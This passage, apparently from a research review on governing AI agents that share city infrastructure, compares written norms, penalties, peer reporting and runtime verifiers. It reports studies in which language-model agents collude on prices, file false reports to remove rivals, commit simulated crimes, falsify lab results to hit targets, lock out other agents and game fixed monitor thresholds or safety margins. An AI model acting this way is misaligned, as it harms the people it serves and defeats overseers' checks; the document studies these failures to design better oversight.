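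Referral also takes time. In a test with three coding agents, coordination took about 69 seconds when the agents worked one at a time with human mediation, and 3 seconds under the protocol. A person who had to wake up, read a summary and call another authority would need far longer. Ma and colleagues suggest letting the decision-maker set a rule beforehand, such as never choosing an option that keeps ambulances waiting for more than ten seconds. The referral then happens before the storm, and the agents follow the resulting ranking during it.

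### Should the agents agree at all?

All these methods treat clashes as something to eliminate, but Hu (2026) argues in *Kami of the Commons* that some are worth having. Like Tang, Hu imagines AI stewards modelled on the local spirits of Shinto. Tang wanted the stewards to prevent conflict by agreeing on rules, whereas Hu wants them to contest one another openly.

The idea comes from a three-hour workshop in Chiang Mai, Thailand, in January 2026. Fifteen participants designed stewards for families, archives and community resources in groups, then spent 20 minutes attacking their own designs. Hu calls the work "a provocation, not an empirical study" and notes that the participants were unusually familiar with technology and shared resources.

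One problem that emerged was conflict between stewards, or "kami versus kami". The same person may belong to a family, a project and a neighbourhood, each with its own steward. The family's steward asks that person to come home for dinner, the project's steward asks for a code review, and the neighbourhood's steward calls a meeting. People now settle such conflicts for themselves, but in Hu's scenario the stewards would bargain over them. Hu thinks open contest is healthier than forced consensus, provided that people can see and audit the bargaining and can leave a steward's group. A rule that nobody challenges can last too long. As one participant put it, "Once you set the rule, they can execute that forever." A steward designed by a majority may also neglect the minority.

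This is a serious objection to a norm meant only to keep agents from clashing. If the agents by the river had settled on serving the housing estate last and the relief agent challenged this, the dispute might be the first sign to anyone at the county office that something was wrong.

The objection is much weaker for urgent decisions about infrastructure. If the water will reach the basement in 25 minutes, a ten-minute argument uses up two-fifths of the time. The delay harms the patients and drivers, who have no part in the argument. It also helps whichever agent prefers the default.

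The agents could instead contest the ranking before the storm and, once it is over, the record of what happened. During the storm, an agent that disagreed with the ranking would log its objection and comply. But if an objection contains a new fact, such as the traffic agent's report that a bus full of patients has stalled on the river road, the pumping agent should take it into account immediately, because it changes what the norm requires. Ghoroghi's building example uses two tiers of rules, and a city could similarly keep a short list of settled priorities for emergencies and leave most other matters open to dispute.

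Many of a city's clashes are slow enough for the kind of contest Hu wants. For instance, agents for two parts of Chattanooga could argue for weeks over traffic signal timings that help one area and harm the other, so people who live on the busier streets would have time to join in.

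## Will agents obey a norm that is only written down?

The four river agents can settle their priorities before a storm, but the agreement helps only if they keep it during the storm, when doing so will disadvantage at least one of their principals. The easiest way to give an agent a norm is to write it into its prompt, the instructions that a language model reads before it acts. *Enforcement* adds someone who detects breaches and penalises them afterwards. The most direct comparison of the two comes from a simulated market in which breaking the norm was profitable.

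### Two firms and two products

The experiment in *Institutional AI* put language models in charge of two firms that both make products A and B. Each round, a firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of a product falls as the firms' combined output of it rises. Economists call this Cournot competition.

Suppose a product's price is $100 minus half of the firms' combined output. One firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. These values come from an earlier market that the researchers set out to replicate.

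| | The firms compete | The firms divide the market |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's output of its cheaper product | 46.7 | 60 |
| Its output of the other product | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price of each product | $63.33 | $70 |
| Each firm's profit per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |

In the first column, neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. In the second column, each firm leaves one product to its rival, and customers pay more for fewer units. Either firm could earn an extra $200 that round by breaking this arrangement and making 20 units of its rival's product. The firms face a similar temptation to the two agents on the sagging feeder, except that here the agents' cooperation harms everyone else.

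The researchers judged collusion by how the firms divided the market, since firms can do this without exchanging messages. They measured *specialisation*, which is 0 if a firm makes equal amounts of both products and 1 if it makes only one. They also measured *concentration*, the sum of the firms' squared market shares, which is 0.5 if the firms split a product equally and 1 if one firm makes all of it.

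Firms with different costs specialise a little even when they compete, so the researchers counted only the excess over the competitive level. In the example, complete division raises specialisation from 0.27 to 1, an excess of 267%, and concentration from 0.54 to 1, an excess of 86%. They sorted each run into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run reached tier 4 if the excess was more than 150% for specialisation, more than 80% for concentration, or more than 100% for specialisation and 50% for concentration at the same time.

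### A ban with and without penalties

The researchers compared three versions of this market. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, a notice in each firm's prompt prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production to raise prices. The notice warned that someone might monitor the firms, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored it. It also told each firm to choose the quantities that would maximise its own profit.

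The third version had an automatic monitor that applied fixed thresholds to the firms' published output. It checked for specialisation, concentration, and firms that changed their output in step or kept it nearly identical. A firm that crossed the thresholds first got a warning. If it carried on, it paid fines of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the software could shut it out of the market for several rounds.

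A firm could also return to good standing. After two clean rounds, it earned a credit that it could use to lower its fine by one level. Warnings and suspensions also expired. Before every round, each firm read a notice with its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover.

The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each of the six pairs played 15 runs of each version, for a total of 90 runs per version.

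| Average result | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess specialisation (the more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Excess concentration | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

On average, the written ban had almost no effect. It seems to have helped with a pair of Grok firms, whose average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40, and hurt with a pair of GPT-5 Mini firms, whose average tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The ban may have drawn GPT-5 Mini's attention to a profitable strategy, though with 15 runs per pair the rise could also be chance. Monitoring and penalties lowered the average tier for all six pairs.

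Even so, the firms did not consistently follow the rule. The monitor acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. Every run still showed at least mild signs of collusion.

As with the sagging feeder, a fine deters a breach only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round. The lowest fine would take $630 of an $1,800 profit, so it would deter a firm that expected to pay it in at least 57% of rounds. The highest fine would take the whole profit, so it would deter a firm that expected to pay it in only 20% of rounds. The written ban carried no penalty, so it gave a firm that cared only about profit no reason to comply.

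### What the market experiment leaves open

The third version differed from the second in its penalties and in what firms were told. Firms didn't see the text of the ban, but they got fresh feedback every round, including advice to "diversify across commodities". No version gave firms this feedback without the fines, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalties and how much from telling each firm exactly what to change.

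The monitor also tracked two of the measures the researchers used to score collusion, so a firm could satisfy both by making more of its second product, whether or not customers benefited. The drop in profit is consistent with more competition but doesn't prove it, because the fines also reduced profits. The researchers acknowledge that firms might learn to game fixed thresholds.

Lee and colleagues object that such studies rely on heavily restricted set-ups, often two agents with a fixed way of interacting. The models were also small, fast ones that are now several generations old. A city would be unwise to copy the fine schedule from this experiment, but the failure of the ban is harder to dismiss, because the notice was explicit and both firms had read it.

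Monitoring was unusually easy in this market because the published quantities contained everything the monitor needed, and neither firm could lie about its output. A meter could provide a similar record for the river feeder, showing who drew power and when. But no meter can show whether the pumping agent really expected a flood when it reserved 12 MWh. For breaches like that, a city might have to rely on the other agents to report what they see.

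### Agents that report their rivals

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when agents police one another. They built three environments in which agents compete for 15 rounds, each with norms adapted from real policies:

- **Marketing:** Agents write social media posts for products and compete for the votes of simulated users. The norms come from Meta's advertising rules and forbid deceptive claims, among other things.
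- **Chatbots:** Pairs of agents answer the same request, and simulated users choose the better answer. The norms come from OpenAI's policies.
- **Fishing:** Between 4 and 20 agents share a lake that holds 3,000 fish. The norms come from a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries and require sustainable catches and honest reporting.

The lake can replace at most 225 fish a round, so a sustainable share for each of the twenty agents is about 11. Each may take up to 100, which would total 2,000. If the stock falls below 100 fish, the fishery collapses.

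In every environment, half the agents were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt produced some of the bad ones by training a model further on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fishing. They produced the others with three increasingly explicit prompts, ranging from one that told the agent to win at any cost to one that told it to get its rivals removed by reporting them.

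Any agent could report another for breaking a norm. In the simplest version, one report permanently removed the accused agent. The specially trained bad agents broke more norms than the good ones in all three environments. In marketing and chatbots they also filed a much larger share of false reports, although nobody had trained them to. One explained that it was "always good to eliminate competition". The mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

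In the fishery, the same kind of bad agent mostly filed accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that this was self-interest, because removing an agent that overfishes protects everyone's future catch. That may be part of it, but removing an honest fisher would leave more fish too. But agents that had only the prompt to win at any cost filed so many false reports that most of the fishery's agents were gone within three rounds.

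As in the fishery, each agent on a shared feeder has a reason to report a neighbour that draws too much power. But on a night when the relief agent needed power, it would also gain from a false report that kept the pumping agent off the feeder. A rule of acting on reports therefore gives agents another way to hoard power.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt tried five mechanisms, each meant to fix a weakness in an earlier one:

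1. **Naive:** Every report removes the accused agent.
2. **Checked:** A small language model compares the accused agent's recent actions with the norms, and removes the agent only if it finds a clear breach. A false report costs the reporter nothing, so it can try again in the next round.
3. **Backfire:** The checker also removes the reporter if it rejects the report. This treats one honest mistake as harshly as a campaign of lies.
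4. **RepVote:** Each agent has a reliability score. Reports against an agent add up, weighted by the scores of those who made them, and the checker looks into the case only when the total reaches a threshold. Valid reports raise a reporter's score and false ones lower it.
5. **EscRepVote:** This works like RepVote, but false reports count more heavily than valid ones, and each further false report costs more than the last.

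Each score compares how readily a mechanism removed bad agents with how readily it removed good ones. Random removal would score 1, and higher is better. The best score in each row is in bold.

| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, trained | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
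| Marketing, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, trained | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
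| Fishing, trained | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

No mechanism ranked first in all 12 settings. EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of them and third in the other. Backfire ranked first in five, more than any other mechanism, because it soon removes agents that file many false reports. But against the specially trained chatbots, Backfire did worse than removing agents at random. A city that doesn't know what kind of bad agent it may face would have good reason to prefer EscRepVote.

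These comparisons have limits. Half the agents were bad, far more than a city should expect, and every agent was either good or bad, with nothing in between. Ye and Steinhardt also note that a sophisticated agent could try to deceive the checker, a possibility they didn't test.

### How a reporter loses its credibility

Every agent's reliability score starts at 2/3, or 0.67, as if the agent had already filed two valid reports and one false one. A valid report adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator. A false report adds only to the denominator, by an amount that depends on the mechanism. For example, an agent that has filed four valid reports and two false ones has a numerator of 6 and a denominator of 7 plus whatever the mechanism adds for the two false reports.

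| How false reports count | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The same as valid ones | 6 / (7 + 1 + 1) | 0.67 |
| Three times as much | 6 / (7 + 3 + 3) | 0.46 |
| Three times as much, and escalating | 6 / (7 + 3 + 6) | 0.375 |

With equal weights, the agent is back at its starting score of 0.67 even though a third of its reports were false. That is also the threshold for a check, so its next accusation would still trigger one without another agent's support. Under either of the other rules, it would need that support.

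The difference between the weightings grows over time. An agent that files 300 reports can keep its score at 0.67 or higher with up to 100 false reports under equal weights, 42 under the heavier weights, and 9 under escalating weights.

Escalation can also punish honest agents that serve long enough. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects one in twenty of an honest agent's reports. After 200 reports, ten of them wrongly rejected, the agent's score would be 0.54 and still falling. This hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds, but a grid agent may run for years. A city could avoid the problem by letting old rejections expire, much as warnings expired in the market experiment.

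### When penalties fail to deter

A penalty changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent acts as though it has something to lose. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) calls this a *stake* and defines it by behaviour: an agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is threatened, whatever is going on inside the agent. The firms in the market had a stake because they were prompted to maximise profit, which a fine reduced. A pumping agent whose only goal is to keep buildings dry has no such stake in the water authority's bank balance.

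*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) found that penalties had little effect on the agent that received most of them. It simulated a town of ten agents, all running on Grok 4.20, that could steal from, intimidate or punch one another, or set fire to buildings. Other agents could report these crimes. The software accepted 42% of reports in the version where proof depended on witnesses, and 92% in the version where it checked reports against a signed record of every action.

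One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Anchor's profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its written reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

This is weaker evidence against penalties than it may seem. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. But agents reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was 69 points even if proof was certain, and an agent that only weighed gains against losses would also have kept intimidating others. The nine other agents committed 11 crimes with the signed record and 28 with witnesses. That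 suggests surer penalties may deter agents without a profile like Anchor's, although the agents with the record also read in their prompt that proof was certain.

The same researchers tested the effect of a dishonest judge. They divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them host the platform. When that host cheated, it upheld all 55 of its own false reports and none of the 42 complaints against its agents. When every organisation checked the record for itself, none of the false reports succeeded. The researchers designed the record system they were testing, but the problem with the host doesn't depend on their design. If the electricity company ran the only monitor on the river feeder, it would be judging complaints about its own agent.

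### Who pays when a public agent is punished?

Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms remove offenders, and the market's monitor could suspend them, but neither response makes sense for a pumping agent during a flood. Suppose the pumping agent falsely declares an emergency and takes 12 MWh from the shared battery when it needs 8. The city has several possible penalties, but most of them would hurt people who had no part in the agent's decision.

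| Penalty | Likely effect | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the agent | The pumps stop unless staff can run them | People in low-lying buildings |
| Move it down the queue for power | The pumps start late | People in low-lying buildings |
| Fine the water authority | Bills rise or maintenance suffers | Customers and taxpayers |
| Fine the software's maker | The maker earns less and may charge more next time | The maker, then its customers |
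| Make the agent repay 4 MWh on a dry night | The pumps have less power when they need little | Almost nobody |
| Check its future claims more closely | Its requests take longer | Residents, if a real emergency has to wait |

Repayment and closer checks look best because repayment reduces the benefit of the false claim, closer checks limit the agent's freedom to make another, and neither stops the pumps for long. Ye and Steinhardt's score could be adapted for this. In EscRepVote, a false report reduces an agent's later influence but never removes the agent. For claims of need, an agent with a high score could get emergency power at once, while one with a low score would get it only after a second agent or a water gauge had confirmed the emergency.

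The check would need a short deadline, and the power should flow if the check isn't finished by then. Otherwise the hospital could flood while the power was held up, because the pumping agent had exaggerated in the spring. An unscrupulous agent could exploit the deadline by making false claims when the checkers were busiest, so the city would have to examine those claims afterwards and take the power back if they were false.

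Ye and Steinhardt also mention milder penalties, such as limiting how often an agent may act. They point out that these reduce the harm of punishing an innocent agent but give a guilty one less reason to behave. For a public utility, that trade-off is probably worth accepting if the organisation itself faces stronger penalties. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that courts, contracts, liability and regulation still apply to whoever runs an agent. A fine on the water authority won't deter its software, but it may persuade the authority's managers to change the agent's instructions or buy from another maker. If the authority passes the fine on to customers through their bills, its managers have much less reason to act.

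Sometimes it isn't clear whom to penalise. In *EAIR* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated company, customer service agents could each approve payments of up to $20, but the total for the quarter was not supposed to exceed $40. The agents exceeded the total in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of those runs, several agents made payments that were each within the individual limit but together broke the cap. The battery site has the same problem. Penalising the last agent to ask would make the agents race to claim first again, so a norm about a shared total also has to specify how the agents share the blame.

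Agents may also prefer not to join a system that can punish them. *PAVE* (2026) recounts that in the public goods game, reasoning models systematically chose the group without penalties, while GPT-4o agents joined the one with penalties. Unlike the designers of that game, a city can require agents to accept the rules before connecting to the feeder.

### Do well-trained agents need policing?

All this machinery would be unnecessary if training made agents follow written rules. There is some recent evidence that good training can do this. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a method that trains a model on documents about the rules it should follow. It cut one measure of misbehaviour in an open model from 54% to 7%.

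In 2026, an AI agent attacked a real software project during a security test. In replays of the incident, the same model began the attack in 83% of runs, while newer models from the same company did so in 0% to 13%.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader comparison that now includes models from 2026. Agents received rules and a performance target that was easier to reach by breaking the rules. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial but could find only 30. One model altered the laboratory results of 25 others to make them eligible. Each model faced 40 scenarios in two versions, one that demanded the result and one that only made it attractive.

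| Model | Runs with a deliberate violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% |

The result for Claude Opus 4.7 is the best evidence that a written rule can be enough, even under pressure, though it is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9% of scenarios. The table also suggests that some of the trouble in the simulated town came from using Grok, which Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose deliberately as the hardest case.

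Agents have also become better at settling conflicts with each other. For Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three agents to each rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about one another. Older Claude models often locked each other out or never settled the conflict. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, though some only after one agent had locked out the others.

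But the same report describes Claude agents that sold goods in a simulated market and were told to maximise their own profit. Even after the researchers removed every private channel, the agents colluded on prices by matching one another's public listings to the penny. They had no written ban on collusion, so the experiment didn't test whether they would obey one. But it does show that an agent's good conduct in an open conflict doesn't reliably predict how it will treat people outside the group.

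*CoffeeBench* (2026) found no misconduct among agents that ran coffee businesses and simply maximised their income. No agent traded with its direct rival or sent it a message. This is encouraging, but the firms in the Cournot market divided the products between themselves without any way to send messages.

The case for light policing is therefore reasonable when a city can choose the model. But by the river, each principal chooses its own model, and the water authority has no say in which one the electricity company buys. If three agents keep a rule about reserving power and the fourth breaks it, the three that kept it run short. Some enforcement also makes it easier for the owner of a well-behaved agent to leave its good instructions in place.

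The city could still adjust how often it checks each agent to that agent's record. An agent with years of accurate claims might need only an occasional audit. But Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors and found that the rate of violations had fallen in five product families and risen in four. If a maker replaces the model inside the pumping agent, the agent's reliability score still describes the old model, so the agent would need to start again at 0.67.

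## Can rules be built into the controls themselves?

A penalty comes after a rule is broken, and fining the water authority doesn't undo flood damage. Engineers can instead make some rules unbreakable by building them into the system, so that a forbidden command has no effect. Researchers call this *regimentation*. For example, a railway can regiment its ticket rule by installing barriers that open only for a ticket, instead of enforcing the rule with inspectors who fine passengers without one.

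A barrier works even on an agent that doesn't care about penalties, like Anchor in the simulated town. But *Governing Governance* (2017) describes two drawbacks of *regimentation*. Someone must be able to install the barrier, and it allows no exceptions, even for a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) adds that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible.

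One reason some rules can't be built into the controls is that controls can only act on what they can measure. The shared battery's controls could stop any agent from taking more than 12 MWh, and the river gate's controls could keep it shut while sensors detect cars on the road. But a city can't build in a duty to report needs honestly, because no meter can check whether a report is honest.

### One hot afternoon in an office building

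Ghoroghi works through an example in which a verifier checks every command before it reaches an office building's equipment. The example is a design on paper with illustrative numbers, not a trial. Besides the verifier, it includes a grid agent, an agent for the building's operator, one for the tenants and one that tracks carbon emissions.

An ordinary rule keeps rooms between 21 and 26°C in summer. The tenant agent may raise the upper limit to 27°C for an event that brings compensation. Entrenched rules rank above this one, and the agents cannot bargain them away. One sets an absolute ceiling of 28°C in occupied rooms, and others protect the cooling plant and cap the building's power demand. Changing an entrenched rule requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human's approval.

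| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:20:00 | The grid agent offers payment for a 120 kW cut in demand from 14:00 to 16:00. The building has 60 seconds to commit. |
| 13:20:15 | The operator agent proposes a 150 kW cut, since a larger cut earns more. The cooling water would run three degrees warmer. |
| 13:20:19 | The verifier predicts 27.5°C on the top floor at 15:40, give or take 1.2 degrees, and refuses. |
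| 13:20:42 | The operator agent proposes a 120 kW cut, with water two degrees warmer and extra cooling from 13:30. |
| 13:20:47 | The verifier predicts a peak of 26.7°C and accepts. |

Pre-cooling raises a building's power use before the cut, which could make the cut look bigger than it was. To prevent this, the contract requires the cut to be measured against a baseline fixed at 13:20:00. The verifier also checks the whole period from 13:30 to 18:00, because a building that pre-cools too much could get too cold, and one that restores its cooling too quickly could exceed its power limit.

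### Who bears the risk of a wrong prediction

The verifier adds the full 1.2 degrees to its prediction when it checks the entrenched ceiling, so it rejects any plan with a predicted peak above 26.8°C. For the comfort band, it uses the central prediction and accepts anything up to 27°C. The 150 kW plan failed both tests.

Ghoroghi's reason is that the parties to a bargain can price the risk of a warmer afternoon. The ceiling protects people who took no part in the bargain, including those more vulnerable to heat than the average person the comfort band was meant for. Applying the margin to both ends of the relaxed band would also shrink it from 6 degrees to 3.6, leaving the building little flexibility to sell.

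The margin is supposed to cover 95% of the model's errors. If those errors follow a bell curve, the rejected plan had about a 21% chance of exceeding 28°C at its predicted peak, and the accepted plan has about a 2% chance. But the accepted plan has about a 31% chance of exceeding the 27°C that the tenant agent agreed to. That risk is harder to justify if the tenants didn't choose the agent that consented for them, and Ghoroghi expects that they won't have chosen it.

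The design also depends heavily on the model's accuracy. Ghoroghi notes that real margins over several hours are commonly larger than 1.2 degrees. With a margin of 2 degrees, the verifier would reject any plan with a predicted peak above 26°C, including the 120 kW plan. The tenant agent's permission to go to 27°C would then be useless.

### After a refusal

Refusing a command is safe only if the equipment has something safe to do instead. In this design, the building then stays on its standing schedule, which the verifier keeps checking against the entrenched rules. The schedule also applies if the verifier breaks down. Blocking a command doesn't guarantee the temperature, because a crowded meeting or an unexpectedly hot afternoon could still take a room past 28°C.

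The refusal lists which limits the plan broke, when, and what margin the verifier used. With this information, the operator agent can repair the plan in 23 seconds. If the operator thinks the verifier was wrong, it can appeal to an independent body, where people review the evidence. An appeal would come too late to save that afternoon's contract, but it could lead to compensation and a better model. Ghoroghi leaves open whether the building's owner, the model's maintainer, the agents' vendors or a shared fund should pay.

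A permanent log, which every party can inspect, records the request, both plans, the tenant agent's consent, the version of the model and the measured outcome. The log also supports rules that the verifier doesn't enforce in advance. For example, a single event causes few emissions and forecasts of them are unreliable, so the building settles its carbon account afterwards from meter readings, and the system penalises persistent overuse.

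### Controls that already overrule the driver

Checks of this kind have a longer record outside buildings. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Software then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in its first years of service (*Auto GCAS*).

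Such a system has to act before anything has gone wrong. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't crashed, but it can no longer stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that break no rule from the smaller set of states in which the system can keep obeying the rules. At the river gate, suppose cars stall in 30 cm of water, the gate takes five minutes to close, and water on the road rises by up to 2 cm a minute until the gate has fully closed. The gate has to start closing when the water reaches 20 cm. At 25 cm, cars can still get through, but the water could reach 35 cm before the gate is shut.

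Engineers have two main ways to intervene. A *Simplex architecture* switches from an advanced but unproven controller to a simpler one that engineers trust. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. An *active safety filter* changes the proposed command only as much as needed to keep the system safe. Given the 150 kW plan, a Simplex system would return to the standing schedule, while a filter might reduce the cut until the plan was safe.

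Ghoroghi's verifier is closer to Simplex and also lets the agent try again. Retrying takes time, but it leaves the choice of a new plan to the operator agent. A filter could have found a smaller cut without accounting for whether the operator would rather pay for pre-cooling.

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the trusted controller is safe. Such checks would suit a building, because a standing schedule that is safe in May may be unsafe in a July heatwave.

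Physical tests with robots are encouraging but small. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), a Simplex system kept a mobile robot safe when researchers deliberately introduced faults. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) reports that a filter prevented contact in all 12 attempts in which a human operator deliberately steered a robot towards the wrong electrical switch.

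Buildings are further behind. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a learning controller for hotel cooling valves. Fixed code limits each valve to a change of 10 percentage points every five minutes, so a closed valve takes at least 50 minutes to open fully, whatever the controller learns. The controller is running on 104 cooling units, but only in "shadow", meaning the software logs its commands without carrying them out. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models for heating and cooling. They judged none ready for industry to adopt and found no sustained use in a working building.

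All the working systems here also have an easier political problem than a city. No pilot wants to fly into the ground, and one organisation usually owns both the controller and the check. The F-16 tests show that software can overrule a controller in time, but not that a water authority and an electricity company would accept the same software's decisions. The pilot can also override the F-16's system. A city might want a similar override for emergencies, but a person would have to hold it, since the verifier couldn't constrain an agent that could override it.

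### How the verifier can fail

A check can work as written and still fail because its model leaves something out. In *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems*, Ruddick (2026) tested four energy controllers on replicas of four houses' electrical circuits in Belgium. A safety layer checked the power every five seconds and could overrule the controllers, but one house's main circuit breaker still blew.

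The safety layer had counted only *active power*, the part that does useful work. Some equipment also draws current that does no useful work but still loads the breaker. The breaker's limit of 9.2 kilovolt-amperes equalled only about 8.7 kW of active power, so the layer was allowing almost 6% too much active power. Checking against the old model would not have revealed the mistake, which Ruddick corrected halfway through the experiment.

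If the verifier accepts a bad plan, the thermometers will show that a room got too hot, but if it refuses a good one, nobody can measure what would have happened. The model also gets most of its data from ordinary afternoons, so it may stay inaccurate near 28°C, where most refusals occur. Ghoroghi suggests rerunning refused plans on a more detailed model, using the weather and occupancy that actually followed, and studying accepted plans that came close to the limit. Both checks are useful, but the rerun still only tests one model against another.

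Sensors are another weak point. Someone who could make the top-floor thermometer read two degrees low could get a dangerous plan accepted, and a false high reading could block a competitor's plan. Someone might also bypass the verifier and send commands straight to the equipment, because many building networks do little to check who is sending a message. Ghoroghi proposes authenticated sensors, software that looks for physically implausible readings, and a gateway that accepts commands only from the verifier.

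Agents can exploit the margin even if they report honest readings. In the worked example, the accepted plan's pessimistic prediction was 27.9°C, a tenth of a degree below the ceiling. An agent that learned to submit plans with a central prediction of 26.8°C would break the ceiling in about one event in forty. The rate would be higher if the agent also learned which rooms the model predicts badly. Ghoroghi proposes limiting the number of resubmissions, penalising agents whose rooms keep turning out hotter than predicted, and widening the margin where data are sparse.

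Agents can become dependent on a check even without trying to exploit it. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents in simulations, many of them with a safety system that corrected their mistakes. In one spacecraft-docking task, a group of agents trained this way succeeded in 92% of attempts with the system on and 34% with it off. Agents became dependent only in some settings, and *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that dependence does no harm if the safety system always stays on. Ghoroghi's fallback rule helps because an agent can't issue new commands while the verifier is down.

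The hardest case is when every option breaks a rule. Suppose the office needs 300 kW of cooling to stay below 28°C on a hot day, but a fault on the feeder leaves only 250 kW. Even the standing schedule now breaks an entrenched rule, so refusing new plans is no longer safe. In one simulation in *Power System CBFs* (2026), a filter reduced the worst voltage violation by a factor of about 5.6 but couldn't eliminate it, because the equipment couldn't adjust any further.

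Ghoroghi lists this as an unsolved problem. One possible approach is to rank the entrenched rules and break the least important one by as little as possible. In the office, the feeder limit might come first because an overload could cut power to the whole street. The verifier would then let the rooms exceed 28°C by the smallest amount it could, and someone would have to move the people most at risk from heat. By the river, the same approach would require ranking drivers against patients, which no physical model can do.

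### Does the verifier become the central controller?

In the worked example, every command must pass through the verifier before it reaches the equipment. Applying that rule to a whole city would give one system a veto over every pump, switch and traffic light. Using local agents was supposed to avoid this concentration of control. A single verifier would also be a tempting target for attackers, and one mistake in its model could affect every district at once.

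A veto is still weaker than control, because the verifier doesn't choose the city's plans and would rarely need to refuse one when there is plenty of spare capacity. But when power is short, refusing one request leaves more for another, so whoever writes the rule for refusals effectively decides who gets power. A first-come, first-served rule would set agents racing to claim capacity again. *GridAnchor* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on a veto alone. In its simulated energy system, an ordinary safety filter prevented every violation but curtailed 50 MWh and couldn't identify for the operator which agent had failed. A log of signed proposals, like Ghoroghi's, would at least record who had asked for what.

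A city could use many small verifiers instead. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes how to connect them through contracts. Under these contracts, each part of the system guarantees its own behaviour as long as the other parts meet their guarantees. Together, the contracts protect the whole system.

Suppose ten buildings share a feeder that can carry 1,000 kW. If each building's verifier enforces a limit of 100 kW, they can't overload the feeder, and no verifier needs data from the other buildings. But fixed limits can waste capacity. If nine buildings use 60 kW each and the tenth needs 200 kW, its verifier will hold it to 100 kW while 360 kW goes unused. The buildings could lend one another part of their limits, but they would need a rule for which ones may borrow when several request capacity at once.

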